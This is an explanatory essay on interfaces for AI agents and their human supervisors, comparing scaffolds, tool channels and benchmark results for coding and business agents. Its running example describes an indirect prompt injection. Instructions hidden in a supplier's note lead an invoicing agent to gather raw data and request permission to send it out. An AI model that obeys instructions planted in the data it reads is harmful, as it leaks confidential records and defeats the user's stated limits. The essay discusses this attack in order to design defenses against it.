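# Designing interfaces for AI agents and for the people who supervise them

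## Agents, tools and the two interfaces

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. People use agents to repair software, fill in web forms, search mailboxes and keep accounts. Ordinary software has one interface, between a person and a computer, but an agent has two. The agent uses the *agent-computer interface* to act on files, programs and websites and to get the results back. People use the *human-facing interface* to instruct the agent, approve or refuse its actions, follow its progress, stop it and check its work. A fault in either interface can ruin a task well within the model's ability. For example, the agent can choose the wrong file because a tool is poorly described, and the person in charge can then approve the mistake because the screen is poorly arranged.

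The following example, adapted from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people approve agents' actions, involves both interfaces. An accountant asks an agent to reconcile her firm's supplier invoices and to send the external auditor summary totals only. An attacker has hidden instructions in a supplier's note among the invoices, and these lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks the accountant for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the mail tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the one restriction she set.

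### One turn of the loop

Early in this job the agent needs to read an invoice. The turn begins in the *scaffold*, the program around the model that runs the loop, manages its history and executes its actions. The scaffold combines the accountant's instructions, the list of available actions with their documentation, and the record of earlier steps into one long text. The model reads and writes text as *tokens*, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. It continues the text with an action, such as a call to read_invoice with the number 4471, often after a sentence or two of reasoning. A *tool* such as read_invoice is a named operation with defined inputs. The scaffold checks the form of the call and whether the action needs a person's permission, then runs it. The result, called the *observation*, is the invoice or an error message from the accounting system, or a new screenshot if the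 agent works through a screen. The scaffold adds the observation to the history, and the next turn begins.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a software-repair agent built on this pattern. At each step, the model wrote a thought and a command. If the output was malformed, the scaffold returned an error message and prompted the model again until it produced a valid command. A loop also needs a stopping point. In this case, once a run had cost four dollars, the scaffold submitted whatever edits the agent had made so far.

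The model produces text and has no direct access to the accounts. Its only information about the firm's computers comes from its training and the text the scaffold assembles for each turn. The accountant, who is even further removed, writes the instructions at the start and may see nothing more until the scaffold pauses for her permission or the agent reports that it has finished.

Agents can act on a computer in several ways. Some write commands on a *command line*, a text interface where the user types commands with options, just as a programmer would. Agents can also use tools from outside services. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open standard that services use to offer agents named tools with typed inputs, which means each input has a declared kind, such as a date or an amount of money. A maker of accounting software can publish read_invoice once through MCP, and any agent that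 supports MCP can call it. Other agents click and type on the same screens that people use.

### An interface for a model

Yang and colleagues introduced the term agent-computer interface for what lies between the model and the computer. It includes the actions an agent can take, their documentation, and the format of the results it receives. They also count how the scaffold handles history as part of the interface, since the scaffold selects which earlier commands and observations appear in the next input, and in how much detail.

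Yang and colleagues argue that agents are a new category of user, with needs and abilities of their own. They start from the fact that few programmers write large programs in a bare command line, and instead use editors that colour the syntax, search across files and flag errors as they appear. Designers can reshape software in ways that nobody can reshape a robot's physical surroundings. So far they have shaped it for people, through graphical interfaces, or for other programs, through application programming interfaces.

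Yang and colleagues took a method as well as an analogy from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. When usability researchers see people fail at a task, they change the interface. Yang and colleagues likewise kept the model fixed and changed its interface. They read its runs on development tasks to find where it went wrong, altered the commands and feedback, and searched systematically over the remaining settings. The model then repaired more software with the new interface than with the ordinary Linux command line.

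### How a model differs from a person as a user

An accountant who opens a sheet of 2,000 invoice lines can look at only the three she needs, but a model uses memory and computation on every line, whether or not it matters. Its *context window*, the number of tokens it can process at once, is also limited. Yang and colleagues tested two models, with windows of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, and judged Llama 3's window of 8,000 too small for the work. If each invoice line takes 20 tokens, the sheet takes 40,000, nearly a third of the 128,000-token window. The scaffold also sends the history again on every turn, so if the sheet stays in the history for ten more turns, the model receives it ten more times. Caching can lower the price of the repeats but frees no space in the window. SWE-agent's scaffold therefore shortens each observation before the last five to a single line.

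Irrelevant text can also mislead a model. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which distracting material lowered performance, and they saw a related problem when they tried a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as human editors do. The agents tended to step through every match, sometimes until the budget or the context window ran out, whereas a person would stop after a few. The agents ran on 2024 models, and current ones are much stronger, so designers should measure the size of this effect on the model they are using.

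Hostile text is a more serious problem. Instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of tokens, so a sentence in a supplier's note can work as a command. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection* (a prompt is the text given to a model). A clerk would probably question a supplier's note that said to copy out all the invoice rows, but Hossain and colleagues, drawing on several earlier security studies, say it is easy to make agents deviate from their task in this way.

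A model also depends heavily on names and descriptions. A person who sees a button marked "Export" can look at the rest of the page, recall what happened last month or ask a colleague. A model that finds a tool named export, with no description, has little to go on in deciding whether the tool will produce totals or rows. In *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue that software for agents needs explicit operation names, typed inputs, and stated side effects and ways of failing, all in descriptions short enough for a limited context window. They reason that people can infer what an interface leaves out, while the same omission becomes a cause of failure for an agent. This is a position paper without experiments, and the contrast is probably too sharp, since models also infer a good deal from context. The advice is still sound, because a wrong guess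 about export could send the auditor the wrong file.

The gap between agents and people in using graphical programs has narrowed since Yang and colleagues wrote that models lacked the visual understanding to operate them directly. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven agents, announced in 2024 and 2025, that operate such programs on desktops, in web browsers and on phones. Agents can thus often use interfaces made for people, and experiments can determine whether they work better with interfaces of their own.

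### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Both interfaces pose the same two problems for their users. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes these problems as gulfs between a user and a machine. The *gulf of execution* runs from the user's goals to the state of the system, and the user crosses it by working out how to do what they want. The *gulf of evaluation* runs from the state of the system back to the goals, and the user crosses it by working out what happened and whether it is what they wanted. A designer narrows the first gulf by offering commands that match how the user thinks about the task, and the second by giving output that the user can easily perceive, interpret and judge.

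Their example of the gulf of evaluation is an operator who wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank. The meter shows only the current level, so the operator has to read it repeatedly and work out the rate in his head. Displaying the rate would remove that work.

The gulf of execution is wide for an agent on a bare command line. To reconcile invoices there, the model has to combine commands for searching, extracting and adding, many of which have dozens of options. A tool that takes an invoice number and returns the matching payment lets it act at the level of the task. Hutchins and colleagues warn that specialised commands make the expected tasks easy but can make others impossible, and that a system that keeps adding commands to cover every case ends up with more of them than even its experts know. For an agent, each tool's description also takes up tokens. The gulf of evaluation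 comes after the action. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, and an empty observation gives the model little evidence of whether the command worked. SWE-agent instead returns a message stating that the command ran successfully and produced no output.

The accountant's gulf of execution is the gap between what she means by "summary totals only" and anything that will hold the agent to it. She can type the words in a second, but they don't block a file of raw rows. Her gulf of evaluation lies in the *trace*, the record of the agent's actions, its observations and any reasoning it wrote down. The trace shows that report.csv came from raw rows, but this appears several steps before the request to send the file, among unrelated entries. Like the meter on the water tank, the trace contains every fact but leaves her to work out the important one, here by connecting the two entries herself.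 Hossain and colleagues argue that a full trace in time order widens the gulf of evaluation for this reason.

Delegation thus tends to narrow the gulf of execution for the supervisor but widen the gulf of evaluation. She can state a goal in plain words instead of working through menus and spreadsheets, but she no longer sees each change as it happens. Hutchins and colleagues similarly argued that users of any conversational interface deal with descriptions of objects and lose direct contact with the objects themselves.

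### Direct manipulation, delegation and what is left for people

Researchers argued about this exchange long before language models existed. In *Direct Manipulation*, a 1983 article, Ben Shneiderman praised systems that keep the objects of interest in view and let people change them through rapid, reversible, incremental actions instead of complex commands. His favourite example was driving. A driver turns the wheel and sees the road shift at once, but many office systems of the time worked as if he had to type LEFT 30 DEGREES and then type a second command to learn his position. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) argued opposing sides in a public debate, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Pattie Maes, who built software agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that computer networks had become too large and changeable, and their users too busy and too little trained,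 for people to do everything themselves. She said that even with a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine, she would still want someone else to repair it. Shneiderman replied that users need to predict and control what a system does if they are to take responsibility for the outcome. Maes agreed that users must never feel out of control, and she regarded agents as a complement to direct manipulation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already examined what happens to the person who keeps the responsibility when an industrial plant is automated, the plant's operator. Designers leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Automation can make the hard parts of the job harder by taking away the easy parts, because an operator who has to step in is out of practice and has no up-to-date picture of the process. The operator cannot simply watch for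 trouble either, since even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

The accountant is in much the same position. If she had reconciled the invoices herself, she would know what report.csv contained. Because the agent did the matching, she has to judge the request without that knowledge. But she has more time than some of Bainbridge's operators, who had only minutes or seconds before a physical process got out of control. She can leave the request unanswered and open the file. For that she needs an ordinary, readable view of the firm's documents, which supports Maes's remark that an agent is no substitute for a good application interface.

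Liang and colleagues found that many old design questions remain for present-day agents, and that greater autonomy and generality make some of them harder. They drew up a list of such questions from a review of eleven agents, refined it in interviews with eight practitioners, and checked it with twenty users in sessions where a researcher secretly played the agent. Its four main headings are how users make requests, how the agent's activity is explained to them, what control they have, and what they believe the agent can do. The list sets out the choices without ranking them. In one example, a designer planning an agent to order coffee from a shop's website cannot tell whether the agent should consult the customer often, send one summary at the end, or do something in between.

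## Deciding whether the agent needs an interface of its own

Every Linux computer has a command line, and the agent that reconciles the accountant's invoices could use it. A designer can also write commands specially for the agent. These take time to write and maintain, and their descriptions take up tokens on every turn, so they are worth adding only if they bring a clear benefit. They brought one in 2024, but models have since become far better at using an ordinary command line, and the results of newer experiments are more mixed.

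### SWE-agent, the founding experiment

Yang and colleagues tested their agent, SWE-agent, on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 software-repair tasks from twelve Python packages. In each task, the agent receives a problem report and a copy of the package's code. It solves the task if the edited code passes all of the task's tests.

SWE-agent could still use the Linux *shell*, the program that runs typed commands, but Yang and colleagues added commands for searching, reading and editing. The search commands look for a file name, or for a string within a file or directory, and list the matches in a single observation. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the agent receives none of them, only a suggestion to write a more specific query. To read a file, the agent opens it in a viewer that shows 100 numbered lines at a time, with the file's total length and the number of lines above and below.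 The agent can scroll or jump to a given line.

The edit command takes a first line, a last line and the text to replace that range. A syntax checker then looks for mistakes such as wrong indentation or an extra bracket. If it finds a serious one, the scaffold discards the edit, shows the agent the error and asks it to try again. Otherwise the viewer displays the changed lines at once. In a plain shell, the agent would have to rewrite the whole file or use a substitution command that is awkward for changes of several lines, and neither prints the result. SWE-agent's scaffold also collapses older observations, which keeps outdated views of files out of the model's input.

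SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the full benchmark using GPT-4 Turbo. The best earlier system, which retrieved likely files and had a model write a fix in one pass, had solved 3.8%. To find out which parts of the interface mattered, Yang and colleagues changed one part at a time and ran the agent on a subset of 300 tasks.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
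| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search that shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| No search tool | 15.7% |
| Viewer showing 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history of observations | 15.0% |
| No worked example at the start | 16.3% |

The edit command made the largest difference, and the agent solved 23 fewer tasks without it. Even with the command and the checker, just over half of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit. An attempted edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after a single failure the chance dropped to 57.2%. Rejecting a broken edit immediately at least kept the agent from building on it. The smaller gaps in the table are less certain, since three percentage points on this subset is only nine tasks.

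The one-by-one search tool, modelled on human code editors, opened each match in the viewer with the lines around it, so the agent could start editing as soon as it saw the right code. Yet the agent did better without a special search tool, when it had only the shell's own search commands, which print every match in one observation. With the one-by-one tool, each match took a full turn of the loop, so an agent could spend 40 turns stepping through 40 matches. The version that listed the matches together needed only one turn. A special interface can therefore be worse than none if its designer copies a human habit without counting how many turns the agent will need.

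Yang and colleagues say in their introduction that SWE-agent solved 10.7 percentage points more tasks than an agent with only the shell. That comparison favours SWE-agent, which started with a demonstration (a worked example of a solved task), while the shell agent had none and solved 7.3%. With a demonstration, the shell agent solved 11.0%, which reduces the gain to 7 points. If neither agent has a demonstration, the gain is 9 points. The demonstration added 3.7 points for the shell agent and 1.7 for SWE-agent, which fits the designers' view that simple commands with short documentation need less explaining.

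### The same group's shell-only agent

In July 2025 the group behind SWE-agent released mini-SWE-agent, which drops nearly everything described above. Its only tool is the shell, and each command runs in a separate process. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. It doesn't collapse old observations, so the history grows with every step. The developers write on its project page that they heavily emphasized special interfaces in 2024, and that a year later much of this was unnecessary for building a useful agent. They now recommend mini-SWE-agent as the default and keep SWE-agent for people who want to experiment with tools or ways of handling history.

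The SWE-agent developers reported that the new program, using Claude Sonnet 4, solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. Anthropic, which makes the model, had reported 70% with its own scaffold. The developers said they were stunned that such a small system came so close after they had spent more than a year on SWE-agent. They attributed the result to changes in how companies train models. Earlier models were optimised for chat and needed elaborate scaffolds to do useful work, but by 2025 companies were training models specifically to write code as agents.

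Scores have since risen a great deal. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark because it no longer distinguishes between them.

These figures can't be compared directly with SWE-agent's 18.0%, which came from a different set of tasks. Some of the rise may also come from memorization, since the tasks are real problems with public solutions that may have been in the training data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, whose makers write every task from scratch to limit this problem. DeepSWE's makers also run all current models through mini-SWE-agent. The high scores show that a current model can repair software very well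 without a special interface, but they don't show whether it would do better with one.

### The same model in two scaffolds

Answering that requires running one model both ways. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects such pairs of results for SWE-bench Verified, and Vals AI has a few more. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares scaffolds on a harder benchmark with four programming languages. Two other leaderboards contain pairs, Terminal-Bench for work in a command-line terminal and Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* for questions about large codebases. In most pairs, the richer scaffold is a commercial coding agent, either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

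| Source | Model | Shell only | Richer scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% (shell and editing tools) | +10.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% (shell and editing tools) | +7.5 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% (developer's scaffold) | +2.0 |
| Vals AI | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 76.4% (Codex) | −6.2 |
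| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% (Claude Code) | −2.8 |
| CAIS | GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% (Codex) | +4.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% (Codex) | +12.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% (Codex) | +14.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% (Codex) | +5.2 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% (Claude Code) | +4.3 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% (Claude Code) | +2.7 |
| Scale Labs | GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 40.8% (Codex) | +4.5 |
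| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.0% | 33.3% (Claude Code) | +3.3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, extra tools help less as models improve, and the two newest models in these pairs do better without them. On the other benchmarks, even strong models still gain roughly three to five points from extra tools. Weaker models gain much more. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 improved by 12 and 15 points in Codex, and CAIS reports a gap of 25 points for the older GPT-5.

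Differences of two or three points deserve little weight. Vals AI measured Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4% with mini-SWE-agent, while the survey gives 74.2% for the same model and program. That gap is as large as the one between the shell and the developer's own scaffold. The SWE-bench maintainers warn on their website that results from different major versions of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable. On Terminal-Bench, each score has a margin of error of 2.0 to 2.5 points.

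The pairs differ in more than their tools. Codex and Claude Code have their own instructions and ways of managing history, and they may set the model to think for more or less time. In the Vals AI runs, Claude Opus 4.8 took about two minutes and $0.67 per task in Claude Code, against nine and a half minutes and $1.92 with mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 was also faster and cheaper in Codex. The lower scores may come from less work on each task, and some buyers would accept lower scores at that price.

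Familiarity could also explain part of the gains. The change log of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions precautions against overriding the "Codex native tools" of recent OpenAI models. A model trained with particular tools may do better with them because it has practised, whatever the quality of their design. An outside designer who writes new commands would not get that advantage.

### Similar abilities, arranged differently

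A cleaner experiment keeps what the agent can do roughly constant and changes only how the tools present it. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) did this with six sets of tools. One had only the shell. Another added simple commands for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files, all of which the shell could already do. A third added a search tool that takes a question in ordinary language and has another copy of the model run normal shell searches to answer it, without a special index. In the fourth, the agent wrote Python code instead of making separate tool calls. The last two gave the agent a place to write notes or to keep a list of hypotheses.

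The study used 65 repair tasks from a benchmark designed to limit contamination from training data, and three models: Qwen3Coder-30B, which was the weakest, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted each task ten times with each of the six sets of tools, making 11,700 runs in all. For any given model, the average share of tasks solved was broadly similar across the sets, so the arrangement of the tools made little difference to whether the agent could repair the code.

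It did affect how reliably the agent repeated a success. Xu and colleagues measured this with pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, pass^k is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts has a pass^5 of 126/252, or 0.5, so even occasional failures lower the score sharply. This makes pass^k a suitable measure for the accountant, who needs the reconciliation to work every month.

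The simple commands raised pass^5 for all three models, but much more for Qwen3Coder-30B (from 0.046 to 0.106) than for Kimi K2.5 (from 0.290 to 0.304) or Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 0.296 to 0.313). The gains for Qwen and Kimi held up when Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 attempts per task. When they ran these two models on further coding tasks as well, the average gain in pass^5 across all the tasks was 9.5 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Kimi.

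Mistakes in using the shell probably explain much of the difference. With only the shell, Qwen made 3.11 such errors per run. The stronger models, Kimi and Sonnet, made only 0.35 and 0.54, so the simple commands could prevent few errors for them. The simple commands cut Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. GPT-4 Turbo had struggled with edits in much the same way. Qwen's errors in pointing a tool at the wrong file or folder rose from 0.52 to 0.97 per run, perhaps because the stricter tools reported mistakes that the shell had not.

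The commands also increased input tokens by about 20% for the stronger models, Kimi and Sonnet, while Qwen's fell by 32%. Kimi and Sonnet often combined several operations in one line of shell, and the separate commands split this work over more turns. Writing Python reduced the number of turns for all three models, because one block of code can search, edit and run a test. The average fell from 77 to 46 for Qwen, from 65 to 47 for Kimi and from 80 to 55 for Sonnet.

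Each turn uses many tokens because the scaffold sends the history again. Suppose the invoice agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and history, and each call to read_invoice adds 300 tokens. If it reads 40 invoices one per turn, the model receives 40 × 10,000 tokens of opening text plus 300 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) tokens of accumulated results, or 634,000 in all. A script that reads all 40 and prints only the mismatches needs one turn and 10,000 input tokens. Code isn't the better choice for every model, however. Qwen's pass^5 fell from 0.046 to 0.016 when it had to write Python.

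The ordinary-language search led all three models to read a wider range of files and find more of the relevant ones. Sonnet read 64.3% of the relevant files, up from 57.8%. It also opened more irrelevant files, and the final repairs were hardly more varied. The tools for notes and hypotheses did little. The notes mostly repeated reasoning the models wrote anyway, and the models seldom recorded more than one hypothesis. Xu and colleagues limit this finding to simple text tools like theirs, which supply no new information and don't force a different way of working.

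### When a special interface pays

The evidence since 2024 supports starting with the general interface the model already knows and adding a command only to address a failure or inefficiency seen in its runs. A command that makes up for clumsy edits or malformed shell syntax will probably become less useful when a better model arrives. The designer can check by running the same tasks with and without the command on a weaker and a stronger model. If the gain nearly disappears with the stronger model, the command should be easy to remove, and the designer should repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. Without repeated comparisons, an old command may remain and split up work that the new model could do in one step.

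Such a command can still be worth building for a firm that has to use a small model, perhaps because its invoices must stay on its own computers. Saving money is, by itself, a weaker reason to build one than it was. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 93.0% of the tasks with only the shell, at four cents a task.

Some benefits of a dedicated interface apply even to a very capable model. A command that matches a whole month of invoices with their payments saves turns for any model that would otherwise read them one at a time. A connection to the accounting system gives the agent information it can't get from the shell. If the only way to send anything to the auditor is a command that accepts only summary totals, the agent can't send him raw rows, whether by mistake or because of a hostile note in an invoice. This protection works only if the designer also removes the other routes,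 including a general shell with access to the raw rows and the network.

The results on coding may also understate the value of special tools elsewhere. Developers train models heavily on code and shell commands, and software tasks usually come with tests that reveal mistakes. An accounting package may have no command line, and the model has probably had less practice with it. Wang and colleagues call agent-computer interfaces transitional because they think developers should redesign software so that agents can operate it directly. A firm that buys its accounting software can't redesign it, so it has to choose among the forms of access the software offers, such as its screens, a set of tools or a way to run code against its data.

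## Choosing how the agent acts: screen, tools, command line or code

An agent may have up to five ways to use the firm's accounting package. It can look at the screen and click, read a web page's underlying structure, call named tools, type commands, or write short programs that call the tools. These channels differ in what the model receives, what it has to write, and how they fail. Suppose the agent next needs to find out how much a supplier charged on invoice 4471.

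### One step through five channels

An agent that works through the screen receives a screenshot and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes agents moving the mouse, clicking, scrolling, pressing keys and managing windows on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. To open the invoice, the model might click 412 pixels from the left of the screen and 306 from the top, and the next screenshot shows what opened. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a phone agent that could identify the right element and still fail because of a small positioning error. Here, a click one row too low would open invoice 4472, which looks just as ordinary. The screen can also change after the screenshot is taken, so the click may land on a pop-up.

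Browsers keep a second description of each page for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. This *accessibility tree* lists the page's elements with their roles and names, such as a link named "4471". The agent receives the list as text and names the element it wants to click, so it can't miss by a few pixels. This method depends on how well the site's developers labelled the page. If every row has a link named "Open", the agent has to work out which one belongs to invoice 4471. If the invoice is a scanned image, the tree may not contain the amount. The tree of a large page also takes up many tokens.

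With named tools over MCP, the model receives a *schema* for each tool, which gives its name, description and inputs. For example, the model calls read_invoice with the number 4471 and gets the amount back in a labelled field. The agent can do only what somebody has written a tool for. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to order an iPad Pro from a company's internal catalogue. It found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task.

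On the command line, the agent types a command and receives whatever text the command prints. It might use curl, a common program for web requests, to request invoice 4471 through the accounting system's application programming interface (API). The agent has no list of every possible operation, so it relies on what the model learned in training and any documentation it can find. Wrong addresses and misplaced quotation marks are typical errors. The terminal agent that Bechard and colleagues gave the iPad task made both, but it completed the order after writing its request to a file and trying other addresses.

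An agent that writes programs can handle invoice 4471 together with all the others. Its program calls read_invoice for each invoice number, compares the amounts with the payments and prints the mismatches. The model receives only what the program prints, so a mistake in the program affects every invoice before the model receives any result. For example, if the program counts credit notes as invoices, all the totals may be wrong even though the output looks correct.

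### The same operations in two notations

Developers have argued most about MCP versus the command line. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that published estimates put MCP's token use at about 3 to 35 times that of the command line, but that none of them was peer-reviewed or described in enough detail to reproduce. Such comparisons often change the available operations, the instructions and the scaffold as well as the interface.

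*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compares MCP-style tool calls with typed commands, using the same list of operations for both in each environment. To click a button in an online shop, the model wrote either a call to a click tool with the button's name as input, or `bench webshop click --target 'next >'`. The same program then checked and ran the action. The commands did not go to a real shell, so agents couldn't combine them or write scripts. The study therefore measures the effect of notation without the extra power of a command line.

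Six models worked in three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (buying a product that fits a description) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments).

| Model | ALFWorld: commands / MCP | WebShop: commands / MCP | ScienceWorld: commands / MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
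| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

Commands scored higher in ten of the 18 pairs and MCP in eight. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B did far worse with MCP than with commands and used about 55,000 more tokens per task. On WebShop, it did better with MCP and used about 35,000 fewer tokens per task.

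Most of these models are small. The four Qwen3 models, which produced the most dramatic result, have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model overall, shows gaps of less than four points, which on ALFWorld amounts to five tasks out of 134. A designer using a current frontier model has little reason to expect notation alone to make a difference of 36 points.

The two notations still led to different behaviour in 94.3% of the 2,004 paired runs. Shi and colleagues counted a divergence at the first step where the chosen action, the kind of failure, the outcome or the recovery differed. In one shopping task, the agent put the search phrase for men's dress shirts in single quotation marks, and the apostrophe in "men's" ended the quoted text too early. It searched again without the apostrophe, took a different path through the shop and ran out of steps, while the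 paired MCP run succeeded. An invoice search for a supplier named O'Neill could fail the same way. But divergence is often harmless. In a task about growing an orange plant, the two runs focused on differently described seeds and both succeeded.

Shi and colleagues examined three parts of the interface as possible sources of the differences. *Presentation* is how the interface describes the available operations and their limits. *Realisation* is the format in which the model must write its action, and the program that decodes it. *Feedback* is how the interface returns results and errors. For invoice 4471, these are the description of read_invoice, the syntax of the call, and the amount or error message that follows. They stopped tasks at 338 points and tried all eight combinations of MCP and command versions of the three parts, sampling eight responses for each.

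Realisation, the form in which the model expresses an action, had the largest effect in several settings. With Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, changing only that form from a tool call to a command raised the share of responses that the program couldn't decode from 1% to 87%. This shows how sensitive a model can be, but 87% isn't a normal error rate. It came from probes that used random sampling at selected points. In the same model's full ALFWorld runs with commands, which used its most likely output, 5.7% of attempts failed. The parts also affected one another, so a designer who changes the call format should retest the descriptions and error messages with it.

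Separating the choice of action from its notation can help. When an action by Gemini-2.5-Flash failed, Shi and colleagues had the model first state the operation and inputs it wanted, then rewrite only the expression. Scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all three environments with both notations. In the O'Neill search, a scaffold could keep the supplier's name fixed and have the model correct only the quotation marks.

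### What ready-made tools leave out

A firm that connects an agent to its accounting package usually relies on already published tools, which may cover only part of the work. Bechard and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow tested agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms: ServiceNow's own, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for general business records. They compared a terminal agent that used each platform's API, an agent with off-the-shelf MCP tools, and a web agent that received accessibility trees and screenshots. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost of an attempt.

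| Model | MCP tools | Web | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The MCP agents' low scores come mainly from missing or rigid tools. ServiceNow's 83 tools covered so few of the required operations that agents completed only 11.5% to 18.5% of the tasks there. ERPNext had only seven tools, but they could create, read, update and delete any type of record, and the agents solved over half of the tasks. When Bechard and colleagues gave an agent one generic tool for calling the API, it closed most of the gap with the terminal agents. They stress that the weakness is in the tool sets they tested, since MCP itself allows tools of any breadth.

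However, a generic tool lacks the protection of a narrow one because it lets the agent perform any operation its credentials allow, including exporting raw invoice rows.

The terminal and web agents solved similar shares of the tasks, but the terminal agent usually cost much less. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, each solved task cost about $0.77 with the terminal agent, $1.55 with MCP tools and $4.56 with the web agent (cost per attempt divided by success rate).

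The terminal and web agents often solved different tasks. On ServiceNow with Sonnet, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the web agent failed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. For example, one feature lets an administrator act as another user. The terminal agent sent a request that the server accepted, but nothing changed because the feature depends on browser cookies. The web agent needed two clicks. With Claude Opus 4.6, an agent that could use both the terminal and the browser reached 83.0% on ServiceNow, compared with 79.1% for the terminal alone. With Sonnet, the combined agent did no better than the terminal agent and cost almost four times as much, since it used the browser for 82% of its calls despite instructions to prefer the terminal for data.

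These tasks were simple. Most needed only a few API calls on one platform, whereas the accountant's job also involves email and a restriction on what may leave the firm.

### What the scaffold adds to the bill

Alier Forment and colleagues tested existing agent products instead of building their own. They ran one task on GitHub, a service for sharing code, with seven scaffolds and five models. The agent had to find a problem report, change a file, submit the change for review and count the files in a folder. Five of the scaffolds supported MCP, so the researchers ran the task on them both with GitHub's official set of 44 tools and with the command line. The other two, pi and Tau, had only the command line.

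The scaffold affected input token use far more than the channel did. A completed run took a median of 14,660 input tokens in pi and 288,808 in qwen-code, about 20 times as many. With only the command line, Claude Code used 28 times as many as pi. Claude Code carries 27 descriptions of its built-in tools, and its command-line runs started at around 22,000 tokens, more than pi used for the whole task. Most of this input was repeated, so caching can narrow the price gap.

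The comparison between MCP itself and the command line was inconclusive. In 13 pairs with the same model and scaffold, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Repeating an identical run typically changed its token count by a factor of 1.5, and most of the 13 ratios fall within that variation. Each channel completed 16 of 19 runs, and 25 of 29 in a later set of repeats.

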